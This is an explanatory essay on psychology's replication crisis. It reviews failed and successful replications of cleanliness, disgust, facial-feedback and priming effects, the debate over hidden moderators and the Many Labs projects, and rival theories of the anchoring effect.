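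People often describe morality in terms of cleanliness, as in a clean conscience or a dirty trick. Simone Schnall, Jennifer Benton and Sophie Harvey reported in 2008 that cleanliness makes people's moral judgements more lenient. In their first experiment, 40 students unscrambled sentences, some of which contained words such as "pure" and "washed", and then judged actions such as keeping the money in a lost wallet or eating one's dead dog. Those who had read the cleanliness words thought the actions less wrong (d = 0.60), although the 95% confidence interval just included zero. In the second, 43 students watched a disgusting film clip, and those who then washed their hands gave milder judgements than those who did not (d = 0.85).

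David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated both experiments in 2014 with Schnall's materials, testing 208 people in the first and 126 in the second. The effect size (d) was about 0.01 in each. The original effects were well outside the confidence intervals, which extended roughly 0.3 either way, but small effects remained possible.

Schnall replied that the Americans in the replication had condemned the actions much more severely than her British students. If many of them had already chosen the most severe answer, there was little room for a difference to show. This problem, called a ceiling effect, is a legitimate concern with any scale that has a maximum, but it would have to be extreme to hide an effect of d = 0.6.

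Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and everyone whose opinion lies beyond the end of the scale ticks the last box. If 30% of people are in that box and cleanliness makes everyone slightly more lenient, the average answer shifts only 70% as far as it would without the cutoff. But having so many answers in one box also reduces their spread, to about 75% of its true size. Because d is the shift in the average divided by the spread, it falls by only about 7%. Even with half of the people in the last box, it falls by about 14%.

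This simple model assumes that cleanliness affects everyone equally. If it affected only undecided people, a severe audience would contain fewer of them and the loss would be greater. Johnson and colleagues reanalysed their data in reply to Schnall, using methods meant to allow for a ceiling, and still found no effect. Schnall's explanation is possible, but nothing in the data supports it.

In 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz reported a test of the opposite idea, that disgust makes people harsher. They gave 57 students a bitter drink, a sweet one or water, and those who drank the bitter one judged the actions in a set of stories to be more wrong. The difference between the bitter drink and water was significant among the 19 conservatives but not among the 25 liberals. Those groups were small and split between three drinks, so the comparison between conservatives and liberals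 is almost uninformative.

In 2020 Eric Ghelfi and colleagues published a replication of the bitter-drink study that combined 11 studies with 1,137 people. The effects were smaller than in the original, some were in the opposite direction, and every confidence interval included zero. This was also true of the conservatives, who now numbered 142. A 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin had already found that disgust from any source, including smells and films, increased moral severity by only d = 0.11 on average, and that this effect disappeared after correcting for publication bias. Tastes and smells had appeared to have larger effects than pictures or films, but after the bitter-drink replication, that difference looks like a product of small studies.

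### A pen between the teeth

The oldest and most durable of these ideas is that expressing an emotion can strengthen it or even produce it. Charles Darwin and William James both thought so, and psychologists call it the facial feedback hypothesis. It is hard to test because people who are told to smile can guess what the experimenter hopes to hear.

In 1988, Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Sabine Stepper found a way to make people pose a smile without asking them to smile. They told 92 students that they were studying how people with disabilities manage everyday tasks, and asked them to write with a pen held in the teeth, the lips or the hand. Holding it between the teeth, without touching it with the lips, uses the muscles of a smile, while holding it with the lips alone prevents one. The students used the pen to rate how funny cartoons were, from 0 to 9. The average rating was 5.14 with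 the pen in the teeth, 4.77 in the hand and 4.32 in the lips. This was the predicted order, but the result was significant only on a one-tailed test.

In 2016 Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues reported the results of 17 laboratories that had repeated the experiment with 1,894 people. On average, people who held the pen in their teeth rated the cartoons 0.03 points funnier than people who held it in their lips (95% interval −0.11 to 0.16), compared with 0.82 points in the original. None of the laboratories found a significant effect.

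Strack objected that the laboratories, unlike the original team, had filmed participants to check that they held the pen correctly. He argued that people who feel watched pay less attention to their own bodily signals. Tom Noah, Yaacov Schul and Ruth Mayo tested this in Israel in 2018 and reported that the pen affected ratings of the cartoons only when no camera was present.

This explanation is stronger than an untested one because they ran the experiment with and without the camera. But they had fewer than 200 students in four groups, so the two effects would have had to differ by a d of about 0.55 or more for the difference to be significant. A significant result without the camera and a non-significant one with it do not establish that the camera mattered.

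By then the pen was only one of many tests of facial feedback. In 2019 Nicholas Coles, Jeff Larsen and Heather Lench combined 286 effects from 138 studies and found a small average effect, d = 0.20, which varied a good deal between studies. Coles then brought together supporters and sceptics, Strack among them, to agree on a design that should detect an effect if there was one. The Many Smiles trial, published in 2022, had 3,878 participants in 19 countries. Some copied a photograph of a smiling person, some followed instructions for moving their facial muscles into a smile, and some held a pen in their teeth. For comparison, everyone also made a neutral expression. Some people looked at cheerful pictures at the same time and others saw a blank screen, to test whether a smile can create happiness or only add to it.

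Both the copied and the instructed smiles made people report feeling happier, with or without the cheerful pictures. The evidence for the pen was inconclusive. Perhaps holding the pen imitates a smile poorly, using the wrong muscles or moving them too little. A less favourable explanation is that people asked to smile know they are smiling, and some report what they think the experimenters want.

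In 2023, Coles and other colleagues published six further experiments, with about 1,000 people, that tested that explanation. They told some participants that posing an expression would affect their feelings and others that it would not. Expectations changed the size of the effect, but posed expressions still influenced the reported emotions of people who had been told, or who believed, that they would not. The experiments can't entirely rule out that people may keep associating smiling with happiness whatever an experimenter tells them, but they make it unlikely that politeness towards the experimenter explains the whole effect.

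The claim that has survived, that people who deliberately smile will probably report feeling a little happier, is narrower than the one that made the pen study famous. Strack and colleagues had asked participants how funny a cartoon was, whereas the Many Smiles participants reported their own feelings. A smile could alter an unrelated judgement only if the slight change in mood also affected that judgement, and experiments that used films to produce much stronger moods have had trouble showing such an effect.

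## 2012 to 2020: the dispute over whether context explains the failures

When an effect failed to replicate, its defenders usually pointed to some difference between the old experiment and the new one. They suggested that Belgian students might not think of old people as slow, or that the cameras in the pen experiment might have made people self-conscious. Such differences are called hidden moderators, and psychologists argued for most of the 2010s about whether they explain failed replications in general. Several large projects tested this.

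### The case against exact repetition

Fritz Strack, who had run the pen experiment, wrote the fullest defence with another social psychologist, Wolfgang Stroebe. In *The Alleged Crisis and the Illusion of Exact Replication* (2014), they argued that researchers can repeat a procedure without repeating what it meant to the people who took part. For example, in 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had young women read obscene words aloud before joining a discussion group, to test whether a severe initiation makes people like a group more. The words embarrassed students then but might amuse them now, in which case repeating the procedure exactly would no longer test the effect of a severe initiation.

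For the same reason, Stroebe and Strack thought that a faithful copy of an experiment adds little to a theory. Even if the copy succeeds, the original experiment may still have been a poor test. A conceptual replication tests the theory again in a different way. Their example was the theory that strong arguments matter more to people who think carefully about a message. Researchers had varied careful thinking by distracting people, by making the topic personally relevant and by telling people they would have to discuss it later, and the results agreed. They accepted that exact copies are useful in drug trials, because doctors want to know whether a particular treatment works.

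Their main example was priming. An experimenter can choose the word but can't control the idea it brings to mind, and "old" may suggest an athlete to one person and a professor to another. They thought slowness might no longer be part of the stereotype of old people, even in New York, now that people stay active for longer. In the professor experiments, students might have read about the effect in textbooks, or the questions might have been too hard for extra effort to help. They advised replicators to first use a word-recognition task to check that the prime had made the relevant idea easier to bring to mind.

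On this view, a failed replication suggests that the effect depends on something but does not show what. Stroebe and Strack's best precedent is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith reported in 1959 that people paid a little to say something they don't believe come to believe it more than people paid a lot. Others took about a decade to reproduce this reliably, and then found that it required people to feel free to refuse and the lie to have bad consequences for someone.

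*The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science* (2021) argues more broadly that physicists can reproduce their findings because the causes they study are often strong and stable. In more complex subjects, it argues, causes are weaker, more numerous and more changeable, so effects should vary more by place and time.

### What the critics replied

This defence can be used for any finding, because two experiments always differ in some way that a defender can call a moderator after a replication fails. If researchers identify an effect's conditions only after it fails to appear, they can't use it to predict the result of the next experiment. The dissonance researchers avoided this problem by naming the missing conditions, varying them and showing that the effect came and went. Few defenders of priming did the same. One exception is the Israeli experiment that ran the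 pen study with and without a camera, but it was too small to settle the matter.

The appeal to conceptual replications has a different weakness. When Williams used it to defend the warmth effect, the team that had retested the heat packs replied that reviewers have to decide which studies count as conceptual replications. If one fails, researchers can dismiss it as a bad test and not publish it, while a success is published as support. Stroebe and Strack come close to conceding this. They remark that if Bargh had found no effect of old-age words on walking, "nobody would have been interested in their findings". The same must be true of many later variations. They also say that if the theory of persuasion had been wrong, later studies would probably have failed. But readers could learn of those failures only if somebody published them.

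Evidence on whether context explains the failures came from the Reproducibility Project, in which a large group of psychologists repeated 100 studies published in three journals in 2008. According to Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, 97 of the original results were significant, and the replications were large enough that about 89 should have succeeded, but only 35 did. As Kunert's title indicates, findings that the original researchers had backed up with conceptual replications in the same article were no more likely to replicate when other people tested them.

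Stroebe and Strack acknowledged that direct replication is important when a finding is surprising and only loosely connected to a theory, and they gave the walking study as an example. They thought the second experiment in Bargh's own article had met that need. But the same team ran that experiment in the same corridor, so it shared anything unusual about the first, including any flaw.

A 2004 meta-analysis by Jamie DeCoster and Heather Claypool found larger priming effects outside the United States and Canada, which they had not expected and attributed to quirks of particular laboratories. Stroebe and Strack point out that Diederik Stapel, whose fraud had come to light in 2011, was first author of 15 of the 20 studies behind the difference. Investigators later identified some of his articles in the collection as fraudulent. Stroebe and Strack used this case to show that meta-analyses are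 bad at detecting fraud, but it is also a reason not to treat variation between published studies as evidence that culture matters.

### Rating studies for sensitivity to context

In 2016, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues looked for more systematic evidence by asking psychologists to rate how much the result of each study in the Reproducibility Project was likely to depend on context. NCSE's *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can't Prove Anything* quotes Van Bavel's example of a context-sensitive question, whether African Americans find an advertisement for a "color-blind work environment" reassuring or threatening. The answer might well differ between Birmingham, Alabama, in the 1960s and Atlanta in the 2000s. How people perceive the shapes and colours of abstract objects should change much less. Studies rated more context-sensitive replicated less often (r = −.23, p = .024).

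Inbar objected in *The association between "contextual dependence" and replicability in psychology may be spurious* that the correlation mostly reflects differences between cognitive and social psychology. Of the 100 studies, 43 were in cognitive psychology and 57 in social or personality psychology. The cognitive studies replicated more often (53% against 28%) and were rated far less sensitive to context (d = 1.85). The correlation was −.08 among the social studies alone and −.04 among the cognitive ones.

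Van Bavel's team had found that the relationship was no stronger in one field than the other. Inbar answered with an analogy. People with beards are taller on average than people without, because men are taller than women and grow beards. Within each sex the relationship may be zero, so finding that it is the same in both sexes doesn't show that beards predict height within either.

Inbar's figures imply that the difference between fields would produce a correlation of about −.17, most of the observed −.23, even if context sensitivity made no difference within either field. But with only 57 and 43 studies, the 95% intervals for the correlations within each field run from about −.33 to .18 and from −.34 to .26, so a true correlation of −.23 can't be ruled out in either. Inbar also accepted that cognitive studies might replicate better because they depend less on context. Cognitive psychologists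 also use more within-subjects designs, however, and these data cannot separate the two explanations.

### What each side predicts

A better test is to run the same experiment in many places. Suppose a prime has an effect of d = 0.8 in a quarter of settings and none in the rest, and 36 laboratories each test 100 people. Chance alone would give the measured effects a standard deviation of about 0.2. The differences between settings would add a standard deviation of 0.8 × √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.35. The combined standard deviation would be about 0.4, twice what chance produces. Nearly all of the nine laboratories in favourable settings would also find a significant effect.

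If the prime has no effect in any laboratory, the results should vary only by chance. Of 36 laboratories, about one would find a significant effect in the predicted direction, and about one would find a significant effect in the opposite direction.

Psychologists test for excess variation with a statistic called Q. To calculate it, they square the distance between each site's result and the average, divide by the variance expected from chance, and add up the answers for all sites. With 36 samples and no real differences, Q should be about 35. In the imagined case where a quarter of settings are favourable, it should be around 140.

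### Many Labs 1

The first Many Labs project, which produced the results on quotations, flags and banknotes, was designed to address this question. Klein and colleagues chose 13 effects from 12 studies and tested them on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 27 in laboratories and nine online. Twenty-five of the samples were American, and the rest came from countries including Brazil, Malaysia, Poland and Turkey. Every participant used the same web-based program, which presented the experiments in random order, except that the two measures of attitudes to mathematics always came last.

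The researchers adapted some of the old materials to local conditions. They replaced the dollar bills with local money at most foreign sites. British people in one of the original experiments had imagined meeting a Muslim stranger, so the mostly Muslim Turkish sample imagined meeting a Christian. These changes meet part of Stroebe and Strack's complaint. The flag study kept the American flag, so only its American samples counted as direct replications.

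Ten of the 13 effects appeared consistently, one was weak, and the flag and banknote effects did not appear. Klein and colleagues then calculated that the effect being studied accounted for about 75% of the variation in the results and the sample for about 0.5%.

The 75% is less impressive than it sounds, because the project deliberately included effects ranging from roughly zero to more than two standard deviations. The 0.5% measures only whether some sites get bigger effects overall, so it would not reflect a setting that strengthened the flag priming effect and weakened the banknote one. The separate tests of each effect are more informative about such differences.

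| Effect | Q (about 35 expected by chance) | I² |
|---|---|---|
| Banknotes and support for the system | 28 | 0% |
| Flags and conservative opinions | 30 | 0% |
| Anchoring: babies born per day in the US | 60 | 40% |
| Anchoring: distance from San Francisco to New York | 88 | 64% |
| Anchoring: height of Mount Everest | 152 | 75% |
| Anchoring: population of Chicago | 313 | 91% |

Across samples, the effects of the two failed primes varied slightly less than chance would predict. One of the 36 samples showed a significant banknote effect in the predicted direction, and one of the 25 American samples showed a significant flag effect opposite to the predicted direction. If banknotes had their published effect of d = 0.8 in some settings and none in others, the average result implies that at most about one participant in twenty was in a favourable setting. By a rough calculation, the banknote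 effect could still vary between sites with a standard deviation of about 0.1 without the test detecting it, but that is far too little to explain the difference between zero and 0.8.

The size of the anchoring effect, by contrast, varied a great deal, but the effect appeared in every sample. Klein and colleagues suggest that it varied because people in some places knew more than others about Chicago or Mount Everest. Context therefore changed the size of a strong effect, but not whether it appeared. Whether a sample was American or took part online made a significant difference in 10 of 32 tests. Seven of those concerned the largest effects, and all the differences were small.

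Klein and colleagues found it surprising that large effects varied more than small ones, since people usually think small effects are more fragile. Part of the reason may be that the same proportional change is easier to detect in a large effect. If the setting changed every effect by a fifth, an effect of d = 2 would change by 0.4, but an effect of d = 0.3 would change by only 0.06, which is hard to distinguish from sampling error. The result is therefore better evidence against moderators that make effects appear or disappear than against moderators that change them slightly.

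### Many Labs 2

The 13 effects might also have been unusually stable. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) therefore tested 28 effects, including some that the team expected to vary with sample or setting. The team asked the original researchers beforehand about moderators and other limits, and reviewers approved the protocols before data collection. The team dropped one effect after the original researchers objected strongly. The project covered 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and 86 of the samples came from outside the United States. Each sample did about half of the experiments.

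Fifteen of the 28 effects replicated. The median effect size was 0.15, compared with 0.60 in the original studies. Eleven effects varied between sites more than chance would produce, but most of these were among the largest, and only one was close to zero on average. The standard deviation between sites exceeded 0.2 for one effect and was around 0.1 for eight others. If an effect averages 0.15 and varies between sites along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, almost no site would reach 0.60, which is four and a half standard deviations above the average.

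Results also differed little between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and others. However, *Many Labs 2* did not sample the world evenly, and its average participant was 22 or 23 years old. *Kinds of Replication* (2022) reports a later analysis of 68 effects from preregistered projects of this kind, which found little or no variation between laboratories in most cases.

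A serious limitation of Many Labs is that every site followed the same procedure, so a fault in that procedure would produce the same failure everywhere, with no excess variation between sites. The results therefore could not distinguish a prime that had lost its meaning by 2013, or that worked only when presented on paper, from one that had never worked.

### Letting the experts fix the protocol

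In 11 of the Reproducibility Project's studies, the original researchers raised concerns before data collection, and the final design did not resolve them. Only one of the 11 replicated. Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues argued in 2016 that such unresolved problems were a likely reason for the failures. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested whether faulty procedures explained the failures.

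Ebersole and colleagues reran ten of the 11, with 13,955 people at 59 sites. They ran each study twice, once with the Reproducibility Project's protocol and once with a revised version that experts, often the original researchers, had reviewed for a journal. Some changes were small, such as showing three-year-olds in one study frogs instead of caterpillars as comparison pictures. Others addressed the central complaint. One study of racial attitudes moved from Italy back to the United States, and another recruited students at elite universities because the original researchers feared that online workers would not identify with its stories.

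Two of the ten were priming experiments in which Dolores Albarracín and others had reported that words about action or inaction change how much people do afterwards. For one of them, the earlier replication had used word puzzles that often failed to bring the intended words to mind. The revised version used scrambled sentences instead, the kind of change that Stroebe and Strack had asked for. The original correlation was .21, and the revised version gave −.07, with an interval from −.17 to .03. For the other experiment, the original correlation was .38 and the revised protocol gave .09.

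The revisions made little difference across the ten studies. The median correlation was .37 in the original studies (d of about 0.8), .04 with the old protocols and .05 with the revised ones (both d of about 0.1). Two statistical methods estimated the average gain in correlation from expert review at .002 and .014. Both intervals included zero and had upper limits of .05 or less, so a large benefit is very unlikely for this set of studies.

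Two of the revised protocols gave significant results and none of the old ones did, but only one of those two was significantly better than its old version (.09 against .02, p = .012). If review had no effect, there would still be about an 11% chance of at least one difference that significant in ten comparisons. The racial-attitudes study did worse under its revised protocol. When it was run in the United States again, with materials in English, it gave an effect in the wrong direction (−.16), significantly different from the one in Italy.

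Ebersole and colleagues were cautious about what this means for expertise. The old protocols were already competent, and if the original findings were false positives, reviewers could not have helped. The ten studies were chosen because someone had objected to their replications, so they may not be typical. The reviewers may also not have known which conditions the effects depended on. In at least one other dispute, the original researchers reported that sceptics reproduced an effect after correcting a departure from the original design.

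Kahneman and Bargh had both voiced a related suspicion that replicators lacked the skill to produce subtle effects. Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, compared 100 scientists' attempts to replicate five studies. They used the h-index, which rises with the number of well-cited articles a researcher has published, as a stand-in for expertise and diligence. Researchers' h-indexes did not predict whether their replications succeeded. The h-index measures standing more than skill at running experiments, so this is weak evidence about the delicate handling Bargh had in mind, but it does count against the cruder claim that only second-rate researchers fail to replicate effects.

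### Conditions that nobody has tried

Even Stroebe (2019), who defended the original research, reported that 11 of 14 preregistered replications in one special issue of a journal had failed.

The low variation around zero was found only under the conditions at the participating sites. Many Labs chose short experiments that would run in a web browser, which ruled out having participants walk down a corridor, and both projects could have missed an effect that depends on a live experimenter or a particular decade. Nobody can rerun the walking study on New York students in 1996. But anyone who defends the original result on that ground gives up the general claim. Bargh and colleagues presented their results as evidence of how stereotypes influence behaviour, and the theory was supposed to apply well beyond 60 students at one university.

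## 1974 to 2025: competing explanations of anchoring

Anchoring appeared in every Many Labs sample, but psychologists still disagree about what causes it. Every serious explanation predicts that a high number will raise estimates and a low one will lower them, so the basic result cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers have to test how people get from the number to their estimate.

| Explanation | What happens after people see the number | Result that would count against it |
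|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | They start at the anchor, move away in steps and stop at the first plausible value | More time or effort takes them no further from the anchor |
| Selective accessibility | Comparing the anchor with the target brings to mind facts that fit the anchor | Those facts come to mind no more easily than before |
| Scale distortion | Other numbers look smaller after a large anchor, so they choose a higher figure to express the same belief | The anchor still works after they have used the scale for other things |
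| Conversational inference | They take the number for a hint | It works just as well when they know it is worthless |
| Economical thinking | They stop adjusting when more thought would cost more than it gained | They adjust just as far when time or mistakes cost more |

### Stopping too soon

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by adjustment, and Jacowitz and Kahneman later developed this explanation in more detail. Under this account, someone might find any length for the Mississippi between 1,000 and 3,000 miles plausible. If an experimenter asks whether it is longer or shorter than 5,000 miles, they start at 5,000 and adjust down to 3,000, the first length they find plausible. If the question is about 70 miles, they adjust up to 1,000.

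This would explain why absurd anchors, such as 558 degrees for San Francisco, have no more effect than ones that are just too high, since people adjusting down from any anchor above the believable range would stop at the same upper edge. The effect of anchors inside the range is harder to explain. In 1997, Strack and Mussweiler pointed out in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* that listing prices had influenced valuations of a house even though all the prices were believable, so people had no edge to stop at.

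The theory also predicts that people who want to be right will test each value more strictly and adjust for longer, so prizes for accuracy should weaken anchoring. In most experiments they did not, and many researchers gave up on adjustment as an explanation.

Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich revived the adjustment explanation for anchors that people supply themselves. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka, for example, may start from 0°C, where water freezes, and adjust downward because they know vodka freezes at a lower temperature. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Epley and Gilovich reported that people who described their thinking mentioned adjustment only when they had produced the anchor themselves, and that incentives moved people further from their own anchors but not from an experimenter's. For a while, most researchers accepted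 that the two kinds of anchor worked through different processes.

### Which way to move

Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, offered a simpler explanation. People who estimate vodka's freezing point by starting from 0°C know which way to adjust, but people asked whether a buffalo has more or fewer than 500,000 hairs do not. If they guess 520,000 and then learn that accuracy earns a prize, they may worry that they adjusted in the wrong direction and move back toward the anchor.

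Simmons and colleagues asked 179 students to estimate the distance from Detroit to Phoenix after considering 1,200 miles. Of those told that the true distance was below 1,200 miles, 51% thought they had moved too little from the anchor, compared with 27% of those who got the usual question. In the next experiment, 249 students answered ten questions, and some could win $100 for the most accurate estimates. The prize moved people's estimates further from the anchors only if they knew which direction was right.

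The difference between those two effects of the prize was only just significant. A third experiment gives stronger evidence, because each of its 127 students answered every question twice, first without a reward and then with one. Some anchors were believable, such as 42°F for Boston in January, and others were obviously wrong, such as 86°F. With a reward, students moved further from the obviously wrong anchors but slightly back toward the believable ones.

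This undermines the main argument for two kinds of anchoring. It is weaker evidence for step-by-step adjustment, because people who think harder may remember more about Boston, which would also move them away from 86°F. Simmons and colleagues noted that people could both adjust from an anchor and recall facts that fit it.

*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) provides more direct evidence of adjustment. In seven studies with 5,279 people, participants were less willing to move a given distance from an anchor when that distance was close to the maximum the experimenters allowed. The limit gave no information about the right answer and only made the same movement seem more extreme, which would not matter unless people were judging how far they had moved. Lewis and colleagues present this reluctance to make extreme adjustments as only a partial cause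 of anchoring.

### Against the clock

"Insufficient adjustment" is a vague idea until somebody specifies how fast people adjust. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote it as a formula:

adjustment after *t* seconds = ⌊*t* ÷ pause⌋ × strength, if *t* < number × pause

adjustment after *t* seconds = number × strength, otherwise

"Pause" is the time between steps, "strength" is the size of each step, "number" is how many steps the person will take, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose a person moves 150 miles away from the anchor every two seconds and stops after five steps. They will be 300 miles from the anchor after five seconds and 750 miles from it after ten. If someone interrupts them after five seconds, their estimate will be 450 miles closer to the anchor than it would otherwise have been. A time limit should therefore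 strengthen anchoring if it is short enough to cut off some of the steps.

Röseler and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people in total.

| Task | People | Time limit | Did anchoring appear? | Did less time strengthen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths of rivers | 180 | 2 minutes for 30 rivers, or none | Yes | No |
| Distances between cities, marked on a line | 290 | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds each | No, estimates shifted the other way | No |
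| Number of letters in a grid, with two answers to choose from | 60 | 1 second, or none | No | No |
| Three general-knowledge questions | 368 | 7 seconds each, or none | Yes | No |

Across the four studies combined, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02 (95% interval −0.045 to 0.086). Röseler and colleagues concluded that researchers should discard the model in its current form. But some of the studies test the model better than others.

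Only the first six of the 30 rivers in the river study counted. The two-minute limit roughly halved the time people spent on the task, but most people with the limit got through only 12 to 17 rivers. They spent about 7 to 10 seconds on each, compared with about 9 seconds for people without a limit. The limit seems to have cut off the later rivers without shortening the time people spent on the ones that counted. The participants' reports fit this. People with the limit strongly agreed more often that they "felt time pressure" (d = 1.53), but the two groups hardly differed on whether they had hurried (d = 0.05), which was the question the researchers had chosen in advance.

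The city and letter studies had a different problem, which was that there was no anchoring for a time limit to strengthen. In the city study, people read a true hint that the distance was more than a low number or less than a high one. For cities 411 kilometres apart, they guessed over 600 after the low number and about 440 after the high one. The line on which they marked their guesses ran to 1,300 kilometres, so the low hint left most of it available, and people may simply have clicked somewhere in that part.

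The general-knowledge study is the best test. People saw what they took to be another participant's answer, then made their own estimate of, for example, the top speed of a house cat. The time limit cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2. The anchors had a large effect (d of about 1.1), which was not significantly larger under time pressure. But the margin of error on the change was about 0.4 either way, so the study could have missed a moderate increase. The researchers also excluded 52 people who missed the time limit, and they may have been the people it affected most.

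Other tests of effort have produced conflicting results. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, distracting participants with a second mental task increased anchoring on numbers that the experimenter had provided. The adjustment theory predicts this increase, but it was supposed to apply better to anchors that people generate themselves. For those anchors, FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists one failed and one mixed replication of Epley and Gilovich's 2006 article. According to its title, the second replication found that neither mental load nor a warning about anchoring changed the effect. If both sets of results are right, the division that Epley and Gilovich proposed is close to backwards.

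Röseler and colleagues still think adjustment is the most promising idea, because researchers can state it precisely enough to refute it. They suggest that people move back and forth instead of steadily away from the anchor. That could explain why time made no difference, but this version will need a rule for when people turn back, or it will fit any result.

### Facts that fit the number

Strack and Mussweiler proposed that anchoring is a form of semantic priming. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, people consider the possibility that it is 3,000 miles long and look for facts that fit, perhaps picturing it running the whole length of the United States. If the number is 200 miles, they might picture only Louisiana. When they go on to estimate the length, the facts they have just used come to mind most easily.

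On this account, anchoring depends on the facts, not on the number alone. To test this, Strack and Mussweiler asked some students whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others whether it was taller or shorter than 25 metres. When students then estimated its height, the two groups differed by 1.75 standard deviations. When they estimated its width, the difference was only 0.24. But each group had only eight students, as few as in some of the priming experiments that later failed to replicate.

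Another experiment measured how long 67 students took to answer. Believable anchors made the comparison slower and the estimate faster, as if people reused the facts they had gathered for the comparison when they made the estimate. Absurd anchors, such as a length of 45,000 kilometres for the German river Elbe, affected estimates at least as strongly. The theory does not easily explain this, because nobody knows any facts that suggest a river longer than the circumference of the earth. Strack and Mussweiler supposed that people reject such a number at once and then test a value at the edge of what is possible, so their theory also needs something like adjustment.

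The theory's middle step can be tested by itself. If comparing the average price of a car with a high number brings luxury cars to mind, people should then recognise words associated with luxury cars faster. Mussweiler and Strack reported this effect in 2000, but in 2019 Adam Harris and colleagues reported that they could not replicate it. Stroebe and Strack had recommended word-recognition tests to people who failed to replicate priming effects, so this was a fair way to test Strack's own theory. In 2021 Štěpán Bahník also reported that anchors do not bring to mind examples that match them. Röseler and colleagues think these two results refute the theory.

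They may be too hasty, because other evidence for it comes from much larger samples. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reasoned that an anchor should have no effect if it brings to mind only facts that people would have used anyway. They asked Americans whether New York's average *annual* temperature was above or below either 102°F or −4°F. The high number should make people think of summer. That should affect their estimates of the winter temperature but not of the summer temperature, since anyone estimating the summer temperature is already thinking of summer.

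| Question before the estimate | Estimate for winter | Estimate for summer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5°F | 82.7°F |
| Is the annual average above or below 102°F? | 35.1°F | 81.5°F |
| Is the annual average above or below −4°F? | 30.4°F | 78.4°F |

The high anchor changed only the winter estimate, and the low one changed only the summer estimate. In a further experiment with about 600 people, 102°F raised summer estimates by about 3 degrees when the first question was about the *summer* average, which ruled out the possibility that it was simply too close to a normal summer temperature to have an effect. Neither adjustment nor scale distortion predicts this pattern. The failed word-recognition tests suggest that the cause is not a general increase in the accessibility of matching ideas, or that the increase is too small for those tests to detect.

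### Raccoons, giraffes and a slot machine

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon suggested in 2012 that an anchor changes what numbers seem to mean, not what people believe about the thing they are judging. People gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight if they had just estimated a raccoon's. On their account, 1,000 pounds seems enormous after someone has thought about 20 pounds, so they choose a lower number to describe the same giraffe. The lower estimates are hard to explain by selective accessibility, because facts about raccoons have little bearing on giraffes.

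If the number itself causes anchoring, it should hardly matter what people compare it with. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) describes an experiment in which a number influenced the estimated price of a camera about equally whether people had first compared it with the price of a camera or of a GPS device. Comparing the target with another object instead of a number had no effect. Harris and Speekenbrink's elephant and giraffe experiment was also evidence against the scale distortion theory, because an estimate in tons could influence one in pounds, and scale distortion should not carry over to a different unit.

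Bahník tested a further prediction, that if an anchor distorts the scale, the distortion should be short-lived and using the scale for something else should replace it. He asked 512 people in Prague about the size of 13 things, including the Eiffel Tower and the pyramid of Cheops. For each one, they spun a digital slot machine to get a random number from 1 to 1,000 and said whether the object was larger or smaller than that number of metres. They gave their estimates only after all 13 comparisons, in the same order, so 12 other questions in metres separated each number from its estimate.

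The anchors still affected estimates, which were 234 metres higher on average with the highest possible number than with the lowest (95% interval 173 to 294). The number people had drawn for the previous object raised estimates by only 18 metres, and the interval included zero. The estimate they had just given had a slightly larger effect, but its size was uncertain and much smaller than that of the object's own anchor.

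Defenders of scale distortion can reply that people might have remembered the old numbers, or formed their estimates during the comparisons. Bahník accepts that either is possible. But if people form the estimate while comparing, it is hard to see why a number compared with a GPS device should influence the estimated price of a camera. Bahník thinks scale distortion is still the best explanation of the giraffe result but contributes little to ordinary anchoring. His own result is also evidence against the idea that a number works simply by being fresh in people's minds.

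### Hints and the cost of thinking

Anchoring is not a mistake if people reasonably take the number as a hint, as they might when asked whether a river is longer than 2,000 miles. Someone who gave that number as much weight as their own guess would answer halfway between the two, which is an anchoring index of 0.5. When Simmons and colleagues asked questions in the usual form, the average index was 0.51. An index of that size is therefore not evidence of bias if people have reason to trust the number.

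Under this explanation, the effect should vanish when the number is obviously worthless. It did not vanish in Prague, where people spun the numbers themselves, or when students considered a river 45,000 kilometres long, but it does seem to shrink. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (2026), a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, found smaller effects or none for random numbers, and the study of 1,968 people found weaker anchoring when the number was less informative. Taking a number for a hint probably explains part of the effect in many experiments, especially those that present the anchor as someone else's answer.

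Falk Lieder and colleagues argued in 2018 that it can be sensible to stop adjusting before reaching the right answer, because thinking takes time. In a simplified example, a person starts from an anchor 800 miles from the right answer, each step of thought halves the remaining error, and they lose a cent for every 100 miles of error. The first step saves them 4 cents, the second 2 cents and the third 1 cent. If each step takes 1.5 cents' worth of time, they should stop after two steps, 200 miles short. If it takes 3 cents' worth, they should stop after one, 400 miles short. In both cases their answer leans toward the anchor, because another step would cost more than it saved.

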